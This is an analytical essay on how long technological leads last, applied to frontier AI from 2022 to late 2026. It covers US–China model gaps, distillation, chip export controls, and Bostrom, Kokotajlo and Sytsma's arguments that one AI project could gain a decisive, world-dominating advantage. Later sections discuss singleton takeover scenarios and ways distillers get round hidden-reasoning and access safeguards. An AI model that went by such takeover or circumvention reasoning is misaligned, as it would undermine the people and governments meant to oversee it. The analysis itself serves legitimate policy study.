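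Golder and Tellis's data have the opposite pattern. If the pioneers' leads had been equally likely to end in any year, 66% of them would have lasted at least five years, but the median of five years means that only about half did. Many pioneers lost their lead almost at once, while a few kept it for decades, so a pioneer that still led after the first few years had a better chance of staying ahead.

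These corrections change the answer much less than the choice of average does. A government that expected its lead to last as long as one from 1900 could plan on having five years, but if it expected a lead like those of the 1970s, it would have to assume that it probably had less time. The recent figure of 3.4 years is too low an estimate of the time until an equal rival arrives, and the table's figure of 15 years is probably too high because the table contains famous leads. The chance of a modern lead lasting five years could therefore be anywhere between 23% and 72%.

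Even if leads last 3.4 years on average, about one in eight would last at least seven. Firms have introduced many products since the 1980s, so there must be plenty of leads that long. ASML's is one of them, which is partly why it is in the table.

### Jeffrey Ding's theory of wide use

All these figures measure how long a leader has something that others lack. Jeffrey Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argues that this is the wrong thing to measure for countries. In his account, a country rises by putting a general-purpose technology to work throughout its economy sooner than others do. He calls this diffusion, meaning wider use at home. The usual account is that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits from them.

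On this theory the gains come late, because a technology such as electricity has to spread through one industry after another. The outcome depends on whether a country trains enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to each industry, since a few brilliant inventors are not enough. Ding compares the two accounts in three industrial revolutions.

In the first industrial revolution, Britain's cotton industry earned the monopoly profits, but Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery. Britain had many skilled mechanics, some of whom learned from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the second industrial revolution, Germany had the best chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain most decisively. American factories had adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and American colleges trained large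 numbers of mechanical engineers.

Japan is his most revealing case because it did what the usual account recommends. It overtook American firms in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many people expected its economy to overtake the American one as well, but it never did. Ding attributes this to computers spreading further through the American economy, where universities were training far more computer scientists. Ding and Dafoe calculate in *Engines of power* that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan from 2000 to 2005.

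Ding and Dafoe apply the same idea to armed forces. They reject the common view that a general-purpose technology quickly reaches every military and narrows the gaps between them. Their main case is electricity, which they compare with the submarine, a weapon with a narrow use. Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, and in 1904 it was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat. But its electrical industry was weak, and it fell behind in using electricity throughout its forces. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. War, revolution and civil war must explain much of that delay, so the comparison is suggestive at best. If Ding and Dafoe are right, a lead in wide use can last longer than a lead in invention, because a rival can copy a submarine much more easily than an electrical industry.

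*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a discussion of Ding's 2024 book in which several scholars question his theory. David Kang doubts that Japan could ever have overtaken the United States, since it had far fewer people, and he blames its later stagnation on a failure to reform. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, so the challenge was real. That answers the point about size, but it doesn't show that computers made the difference. Japan is the clearest test of Ding's theory, and there are only three cases.

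Daniel Drezner objects that we can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. He adds that if the gains take decades to appear, few politicians will act on Ding's theory. Ding nevertheless applies the theory to AI in his book, and concludes that the United States is better placed than China to train the engineers who would spread AI through its economy.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the most serious difficulty with that step, though only as a question. They ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers, and so might drive its own spread. In each of Ding's three revolutions, a country had to train people before it could use the new technology widely, and training took a generation. If AI could do the engineers' work of adapting it to each industry, a country could spread it about as fast as it could supply computers to run it. Much of the advantage would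 then shift from having many engineers to having the best AI and keeping it from others, which is close to the monopoly theory Ding set out to replace.

Engineers were only one cause of delay in the past. Factories got little from electricity until they fitted separate motors to individual machines, which meant buying new equipment and rearranging the work. AI could design a new factory, but someone would still have to pay for it, get permission and build it. The objection is therefore strongest for work done entirely on computers, such as programming and some kinds of research, and weaker for farming, construction and most manufacturing.

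## Leads in frontier AI, measured from 2022 to December 2026

Leads in AI have been much smaller than Britain's leads in steam engines or cables. Rival American companies usually release their best models within weeks or months of one another, and the best Chinese models trail the American ones by about seven months. But a small lead can last a long time. The United States has been a few months ahead for as long as anyone has tracked the gap, and by December 2026 no Chinese model had caught up on the broadest measures.

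### One company over another

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each language model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public index starts with models released in 2023, because there is too little data on older ones, so it can't show who led, or by how much, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Epoch counted how many days each record-scoring model led before a newer model beat it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, had taken the lead by June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

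The seven-week figure understates how long a company leads, because Epoch counts models, and a company's new model often replaces its own previous one. When OpenAI's o1 took first place in December 2024, it replaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model. OpenAI had already led for 96 days by then, and its unbroken lead lasted 194 days in total. Epoch's published scores also imply that an OpenAI model led from June 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks, from 18 November to 11 December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

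OpenAI's margin was often tiny, though. In June 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points. Epoch treats any higher score as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Which company leads can also depend on the index. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The safest reading is that two or three American companies have been roughly level since early 2024, and that one company last had a clear public lead during GPT-4's first year.

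### Closed models over open-weight ones

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on computers they control and let customers use them over the internet. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and change the models. Most of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two in July 2026, but only on hacking and other cyber skills.

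| Date | Source | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | general ability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains its method in the most detail. The institute gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for a closed model that had performed about as well as each open-weight one. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, matched a closed model released five months earlier.

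AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer of these long simulations than short tasks, so it treats them as weaker evidence. It couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

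The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025. But AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in April 2026. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 that summer, and AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart. According to The Decoder, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

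The gap has closed and reopened before. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, points out that DeepSeek's V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024. By then OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first of a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering, so followers had to start catching up again.

### The United States over China

According to Epoch AI, American companies developed every model that led its index between 2023 and the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

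The same method gives a similar answer for June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 when it came out on 16 June, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro became the first American model to reach that score, on 18 November 2025. 80,000 Hours estimated in autumn 2026 that the gap was six and a half months.

Meanwhile, newspapers were reporting that the gap had almost disappeared. Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, found that Chinese models were 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, describes the gap as effectively closed, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.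 It too compares test scores rather than dates.

At the end of November, the press reported that the gap was widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said, without giving a source, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The Reuters report that prompted much of the coverage, carried in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, describes delays at two Chinese companies but doesn't estimate the gap. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch finding of a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and an Anthropic model. This is probably Epoch's 16 October result, which covers only cyber skills.

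### Why the estimates disagree

Percentage gaps between models are the main source of confusion, because they depend on how a test is scored. On Epoch's scale, the best Chinese model of June 2026 was about 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap equal to six or seven months of progress. Even GPT-4, which was three years old by then, was only about 22% below GPT-5.5 Pro. On Artificial Analysis's index in late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%. American companies made progress that autumn, but their lead can't have grown from 3% to 28% in seven weeks. The two figures come from different scales, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests.

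A lead measured in months is easier to interpret, but small errors in a model's score can change it a lot. The margin of error on GLM-5.2's score runs from 149.0 to 159.7. The model would be at least ten months behind if its true score were at the bottom of that range, and less than two if it were at the top. The real uncertainty is smaller, since an error in the index probably affects the American models too. Still, an error of two or three points is enough to turn a seven-month lead into a four-month one.

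The choice of test also matters, and companies usually publish the results that suit them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose for it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The government institutes used a test that Moonshot had not picked and found Kimi K3 far behind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says many companies buy training data for the tests they are losing. That improves their scores on well-known tests more than it improves the model in general, and followers have more reason to do it because they trail on more tests. Artificial Analysis now keeps some of its questions and answers secret for this reason.

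Comparing open models with closed ones is not the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, although the two comparisons overlap. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3.7-Max without publishing its parameters, so the model is Chinese but not open-weight. It scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2.

Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead in late 2026, and nobody can be much more precise.

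The seven-month figure measures how far China is behind, so it isn't comparable with the durations in the table of thirteen leads, which give the years until a rival drew level. China could stay seven months behind for decades, as SMIC has stayed about four years behind TSMC. Counted from GPT-4, the American lead over China has lasted three years and nine months and is still running. A single model's lead usually ends within a year, because by then someone in another country has one as good. People who say that AI leads last only a few months are talking about single models, so they don't contradict those who say that America has led throughout.

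### How followers catch up

*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. The companies read what American researchers publish and learn from each American release what is possible. They also buy specialised training data a few months after the leaders do, at a much lower price.

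American companies can also use ideas from Chinese ones. DeepSeek, for example, published the methods behind its R1 model. But ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies make up for their lack of chips by being more inventive, because a company with more chips can try more ideas.

People who change jobs take knowledge with them, and this has probably mattered most for moves between American companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2024 it took first place from GPT-4. Some prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes them as exceptions. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese salaries are roughly an eighth of those at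 the leading American companies.

The most disputed method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends millions of questions to a stronger model and records its answers, along with its reasoning if visible. It then trains its own model to reproduce them. This is much quicker than copying a machine by taking it apart, and the follower can buy the answers it needs from the leader.

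Anthropic has published the largest figures. In February 2026 it accused Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, mostly on programming. In September it raised the total to nearly 200 million and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, attributing 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. The FBI, the NSA and CISA, three American security agencies, also issued a statement on the subject in September.

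Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains, and told a Chinese newspaper in July that they came from its own changes to the model's design. But people familiar with the company told Reuters in November that Moonshot had found it harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and had begun distilling Google's and Meta's instead.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped. The most careful attempt to measure this comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, or compute, as the leading Chinese ones. That should put them about 13 months ahead, given how model ability has risen with compute in the past. IFP also estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, leaving roughly the gap that Epoch observes.

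Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so IFP's estimate implies that each doubling is worth a little over three months. If distillation shrank the gap from 13 months to seven, it was worth about two doublings, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. The evidence for distillation's effect is thin, as ChinaTalk admits, and relies partly on experiments that DeepSeek ran on its own models. The gap could also have shrunk for other reasons, such as the cheap training data or chips that nobody counted.

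Distillation may also explain why Chinese companies have stayed close for years without getting ahead. A weaker model can improve by copying a stronger model's answers, but it has nothing more to copy once it catches up.

Outright theft has so far had less effect. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was setting up a business in China. A thief who obtained a leading model's parameters would gain more, since he could run the model at once without having to catch up first. But he would still need the chips to run it, and he would fall behind again when the next model came out.

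Antitrust law ended AT&T's monopoly but has done little to shorten leads in AI. Two cases against the chip designer Nvidia did not change who leads. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, another chip designer, and Nvidia gave up the deal in 2022. In September 2025 China's market regulator accused Nvidia of breaking the country's antimonopoly law over an earlier purchase.

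### Chips and export controls

Compute is the leaders' main advantage. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of export controls on chipmaking machines and on the fast memory that AI chips need.

Chinese companies have narrowed that gap to 16 times by using American chips. In January 2026 the American government approved sales of one powerful Nvidia chip to China, but Beijing told its companies to hold off buying it. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are meant for games and design work and fall just under the legal limit. Smugglers supplied some chips, and in one case replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

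Renting chips abroad has been the largest channel. American law restricted the sale of chips to China but not the use of chips in another country's data centre. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet.

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for this kind of rental above the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months since July 2025. A person who spoke to Reuters said the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and that its next flagship could slip to the middle of 2027.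 Z.ai had already missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay it into 2027.

Anonymous insiders made these predictions about a week after the rule began. Moonshot was also looking for computing power in Europe, and operators that already rented to Chinese companies had 90 days to get a licence. The rule's effect on the gap won't show until spring 2027 at the earliest.

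The older controls did not widen the gap in public models, but if IFP is right about the value of compute, Chinese models would have been much closer without them, or perhaps level. As in chip manufacturing, the controls seem to have kept the follower from catching up without pushing it further behind.

### Hidden reasoning and unreleased models

American companies also try to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer show their models' full reasoning, and they monitor for customers who seem to be harvesting data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover the hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

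ChinaTalk gives good reasons to expect followers to recover some of this. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models learned a lot from the reconstructions. The reasoning matters less in programming, where Chinese models are closest to American ones, because the customer can see the code and each action the model takes, and a follower can check the code by running it.

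A company can prevent distillation completely by not releasing the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. Anthropic could use it for its own research while rivals had no way to query it.

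Unreleased models also make the real lead longer than the public one. Epoch dates each model by its release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs almost as soon as they are ready. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to allow for this. That brings the lead to about nine months, the figure in Tom's Hardware, without using the November rule.

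The delay between training and release is not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, so the company may have been well ahead before the public index began. Outsiders cannot measure this effect between American companies, because two companies whose public models score the same could be half a year apart in the models they use internally.

A country may keep its lead even if its companies wait longer to release their models. If distillation and similar methods put Chinese companies six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies delay each release by another six months, Chinese companies also have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models might hardly change, or might even grow. The American companies would lose revenue while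 they waited.

### Anthropic's claim that a lead could be locked in

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that if America and its allies act soon, they may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in the most capable AI, rather than a lead of a few months. It recommends that governments stop chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, punish distillation, and promote exports of American AI. In the paper's preferred scenario, a major advance in an American model in 2028 would not reach China until 2029 or 2030.

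Anthropic has a commercial interest in this because Chinese models compete with its own and cost less. AISI estimated that running one of its long network attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The policies that Anthropic recommends would hold back its cheapest competitors, protect its models from copying and help it sell abroad. The estimate may still be right, but Anthropic's interest is a reason to check it.

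IFP's figures allow a rough check of Anthropic's range. Anthropic cites a study that expects America to have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightens its controls. If each doubling of that ratio adds a little over three months, America would have a lead of about 11 months, close to the lower end of the range, provided that distillation stops completely. A 12-month lead therefore looks possible with strict enforcement. A 24-month lead would take about 170 times as much compute as China has, so it would need something more, such as AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic expects.

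Even then, "lock in" is a strong phrase for a lead that depends on governments enforcing rules year after year. The November rule covers several of Anthropic's requests, but Moonshot was looking for other suppliers within days.

In December 2026 Qian raised a different objection, that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in September that democracies could slow down AI development only by as much as they were ahead, and should therefore keep their lead "as large as possible". People in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but no one had a clear answer when Qian asked how big it should be.

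Qian thinks the reason is mostly psychological. Chinese models have been months behind on every broad measure, yet Americans keep finding new reasons to think that China is about to win, such as its supply of electricity. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and a shortage of chips is holding back Chinese AI. If people measure the lead against their fears, no lead will seem large enough, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

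Qian is right that whether a lead is long enough depends on what it is for. AISI, for example, treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as the time defenders have to fix their systems before anyone can download a model as good at hacking as today's best. By its July measurements, that gap is between four and seven months.

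## The argument since 2014 that an AI lead could grow instead of eroding

Since 2014 several writers have argued that the history of steam engines, cables, computers and memory chips, in which rivals eventually caught up, is a poor guide to AI, because AI can do research, including on AI itself. A better model might help its owner build the next one sooner than anyone else could, and the leader would then pull away. If AI followed the earlier technologies instead, a lead of several months would look trivial.

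### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has this advantage if it is far enough ahead, in technology and in other ways, to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get that far ahead, and whether it would then form a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises the chapter for a reading group.

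His answer depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of what he calls the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the past technology races he looked at, the leader was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next project. If the takeoff lasts a few weeks, a leader with a six-month head start finishes before its rivals begin. If it lasts decades, many projects go through it at the same time.

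Bostrom expects progress to speed up during a takeoff, so even a rival that begins its own takeoff just after the leader could be far behind when the leader finishes. He also lists things that could change the size of the gap, such as the spread of ideas, regulation, and governments seizing a project's gains.

In a reply for the same reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world because a small group with a technical advantage still does less further research than everyone else combined. The group normally sells its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought a jump that large was conceivable but unlikely.

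That estimate is out of date in one respect, because AI companies now have budgets much closer to $100 billion than to $1 billion. Reaching $10 trillion from $1 billion takes a 10,000-fold gain, but a project that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain.

Katja Grace adds that even extremely capable AI might give nobody a decisive advantage. If one company's AI did more useful work than all of humanity, but the company had sold copies to thousands of customers, those copies would serve different owners. She also doubts that keeping a powerful technology secret is always the best strategy. Writing could speed up almost everything, but its inventor would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of taking over the world.

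### Kokotajlo's case for gradual progress

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argued that a leader could win without any sudden jump. A country thirty years ahead of its rivals during the industrial revolution might have been able to defeat them all. If AI made progress ten times faster, a three-year lead would cover as much new technology as those thirty years did. If it made progress a hundred times faster, about four months would be enough, and projects quite often stay that far ahead.

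He also explained how such a lead could grow. A project that keeps its discoveries secret can use its own ideas and everything that others publish or sell, while the others can use only what they share among themselves. The secretive project pulls further ahead as long as its money lasts, even if the rest of the world does far more research in total. DeepMind, which was losing roughly a billion dollars a year at the time, showed that a wealthy parent company would fund such a project for years.

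Christiano replied that secrecy costs more than this suggests. A company that sells its technology can spend the income on more computers and research, so one that refuses to sell falls behind. If AI made the economy grow very fast, investors who could afford the leading project one year would be relatively poor a few years later. Kokotajlo accepted much of this but suggested that a government could still do it, because it could tax the whole growing economy to pay for a secret project.

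Another reader pointed out that a company can earn money from a technology without revealing how it works. Google sells the use of its search engine and keeps the algorithms secret. American AI companies now do something similar, but distillation lets competitors learn more from their products than they could from a search engine.

Others questioned whether a company's lead is comparable to a country's. Britain's lead in steam was spread across thousands of engineers, factories and mines. A company thirty years ahead would still have to buy its electricity, machines and raw materials from suppliers who were not ahead, and its own government could take it over. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was much more likely if a state became involved.

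### How much progress fits into six months

People now often call Kokotajlo's main idea time compression. If AI made research ten times faster, six months would bring as much progress as five years do at today's speed. If one company reached that speed six months before its rivals, then by the time they reached it too, the company would have technology they might otherwise have expected five years later.

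MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, show how strange such rapid progress would be by imagining that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in ten years. The United States would have dropped the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably cause a speed-up of about this size. Total human research grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5 times a year, better algorithms make the same computing power go about three times further each year, and improvements made after training may add another factor of three. Together, these gains are equivalent to more than thirty times as much computing power every year. They argue that once AI systems do as much thinking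 as all human researchers combined, total research effort will grow at something like the AI rate instead of the human one.

Compressing years of progress into months makes a lead more valuable but not longer. A follower six months behind may be missing what used to be five years' worth of progress, but once it gets equally good AI, it speeds up too and makes that progress in six months, so it stays six months behind. If the United States and the Soviet Union had both done everything ten times faster, the four-year American monopoly on the bomb would have lasted less than five months.

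For the lead to grow, the leader has to speed up more than the followers do. That could happen if its better models were also better at AI research, and if the followers couldn't get hold of those models or learn from them.

### Bottlenecks, and the evidence on speed

Some parts of research can't go ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up the most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, to speed up much less. Institutional procedures also take time. In 2020, American regulators met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice for such meetings.

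A small share of slow work can cancel most of the gain from AI. Suppose half of a ten-month project is spent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the other half ten times faster and the experiments take as long as before, the project takes five and a half months, which is less than twice as fast.

| Share of the work that AI makes ten times faster | Overall speed-up | Ordinary progress in a six-month lead |
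|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 11 months |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 18 months |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 32 months |
| 100% | 10 times | 60 months |

The slow part of AI research is mostly training runs and experiments, which need chips. AI could choose better experiments or reduce the computing each one needs, so the share of slow work isn't fixed. But a laboratory that automated all its programming and kept running the same experiments on the same computers would speed up its research by much less than tenfold.

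The published evidence from 2026 doesn't show how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call this speed-up the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They say the leading laboratories are best placed to track it, but may be reluctant to share their findings because of competition and the risk of regulation. Outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

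One warning sign they propose is that AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. By the arithmetic above, that alone would at most double the speed of research, even if AI did its half instantly, unless the other half also got faster. Measures of how much of the work AI does therefore exaggerate how much sooner the next model will arrive.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models gives some indirect evidence about whether leaders are speeding up more than followers. The best Chinese models have stayed roughly seven months behind since 2023. If American laboratories had gained a large private speed-up from their own models, the gap should have grown, unless distillation or cheap training data had offset it. The gap would also have stayed steady if AI had sped up both sides equally.

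### One country outgrowing the rest

Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that a country could become dominant without conquering anyone, by growing its economy faster than other countries do for long enough.

The argument works only if the leader grows much faster than everyone else or keeps growing faster for a long time. A country with a quarter of world output produces a third as much as the rest of the world. To reach 99%, it has to produce 99 times as much, so the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's has to rise about 300-fold. If that ratio rose 10% a year, this would take about 60 years. If it doubled every year, it would take a little over eight.

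No large country has kept a growth advantage of even 10% a year for decades, partly because followers copy the leader's methods. AI could change this if a richer country could buy more chips and robots, which would then do the work that makes it richer still. Its growth rate would then rise with its size, so the larger economy would keep growing faster than the smaller ones. If every country instead grew at the same rate regardless of size, the ratio between their outputs would stay constant.

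### The RAND model

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (February 2026) puts these ideas into equations. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an initial lead that reinforces itself until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this doesn't imply that the leader could or would force anyone to do anything. It also doesn't require superhuman AI.

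The model has two blocs of countries and assumes that AI can replace human workers at any task. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology, deployment (how widely each uses AI) and hardware. The gaps are measured in logarithms, so a gap of zero means the blocs are equal. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in all three. After the head start fades, feedback determines how the gaps change.

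While there are enough chips to go round, these equations give the change in each gap per year:

- change in technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *b* × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = *c* × technology gap + *d* × deployment gap

The most important term is *a*. If it is negative, the technology gap shrinks by itself as the follower learns from the leader. If it is positive, a larger gap grows faster, because the leader's better AI is better at improving AI. *b* is what the leader learns from using AI more widely, and *c* is how much better AI encourages wider use. *d* is always negative in the model, since the use of a new technology eventually levels off and followers catch up.

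Both gaps close only if *a* + *d* is below zero and *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*. When *a* is positive, *a* × *d* is negative, so the gaps never close, however small *a* is.

Sytsma's more original finding is that a lead can also grow when *a* is negative. He gives two conditions under which it does.

**The deployment flywheel.** Wider use would improve the leader's AI, and better AI would widen its use. The lead grows if these effects are faster than the follower's copying, which happens when *b* × *c* is greater than *a* × *d*. Here *a* and *d* are the yearly rates at which the gaps in AI quality and use would shrink on their own, and *b* and *c* are the rates at which each gap widens the other. If both gaps would shrink by 20% a year on their own, *a* × *d* is 0.04, and the lead still grows if *b* and *c* are both above 0.2.

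**The hardware loop.** When chips are scarce, the leader can't use AI more widely until it has more of them. But the richer bloc buys more chips, uses them to learn, gets richer and buys more, so a shortage that slows the leader at first can end up protecting its lead. The lead grows if *b* × *m* is greater than *a* × (*h* + *m*), where *m* is how strongly a lead in income turns into a lead in hardware, and *h* is the rate at which a hardware gap would change on its own.

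Slow investment delays these processes but doesn't stop them.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The two blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, whatever the length of the head start, but a longer head start made the eventual gap larger. With fast investment, the leader ended up with 100 times the follower's income in 46% of runs after a three-month head start and in 62% after a two-year one.

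Sytsma counts an outcome as extreme if it reaches that hundredfold gap. To reach it in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Of the 2,024 extreme outcomes, 1,942 (96%) had a positive *a*, and these reached the gap in about ten years on average. The hardware loop caused 80 of the remaining 82, and the deployment flywheel caused two.

In the divergent runs that stayed below the hundredfold mark, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

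### How much depends on one range of numbers

The 96% figure doesn't show that leads in AI are likely to explode. Sytsma drew *a* uniformly at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. In those runs, Sytsma assumed from the start that the technology gap feeds on itself, and people who expect AI leads to erode dispute that assumption.

The results are clearer with the runs separated by the sign of *a*. The report doesn't publish this table, but its totals and sampling range imply roughly these numbers.

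| Result after 20 years | *a* negative (about 1,500 runs) | *a* positive (about 2,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The blocs converged | about 840 | none |
| The lead grew, but stayed below 100 times | about 570 | about 560 |
| The leader had 100 times the follower's income | 82 | 1,942 |

If AI improves itself in a way that the leader can keep private, Sytsma's model produces an extreme outcome in more than three runs out of four. Otherwise, it does so in about one run in 18. Someone who gave this kind of private self-improvement only a 10% chance would put the chance of an extreme outcome at about 13%, compared with 51% across all the runs.

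Even the left-hand column may understate how likely convergence is. Sytsma drew *b* and *c* from between 0 and 1 because, he says, nobody has any evidence on their size. When *a* is negative, *a* × *d* can't exceed about 0.11, and *b* × *c* is usually well above that. The flywheel condition holds in about six out of seven such draws, so many of the runs that converged must have done so because a shortage of chips held the leader back.

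The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on several guesses. Better software currently has about the same effect as doubling the computing power available for AI every six months. Sytsma starts from a forecast that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster, and uses four. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up is unavailable to the follower. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down.

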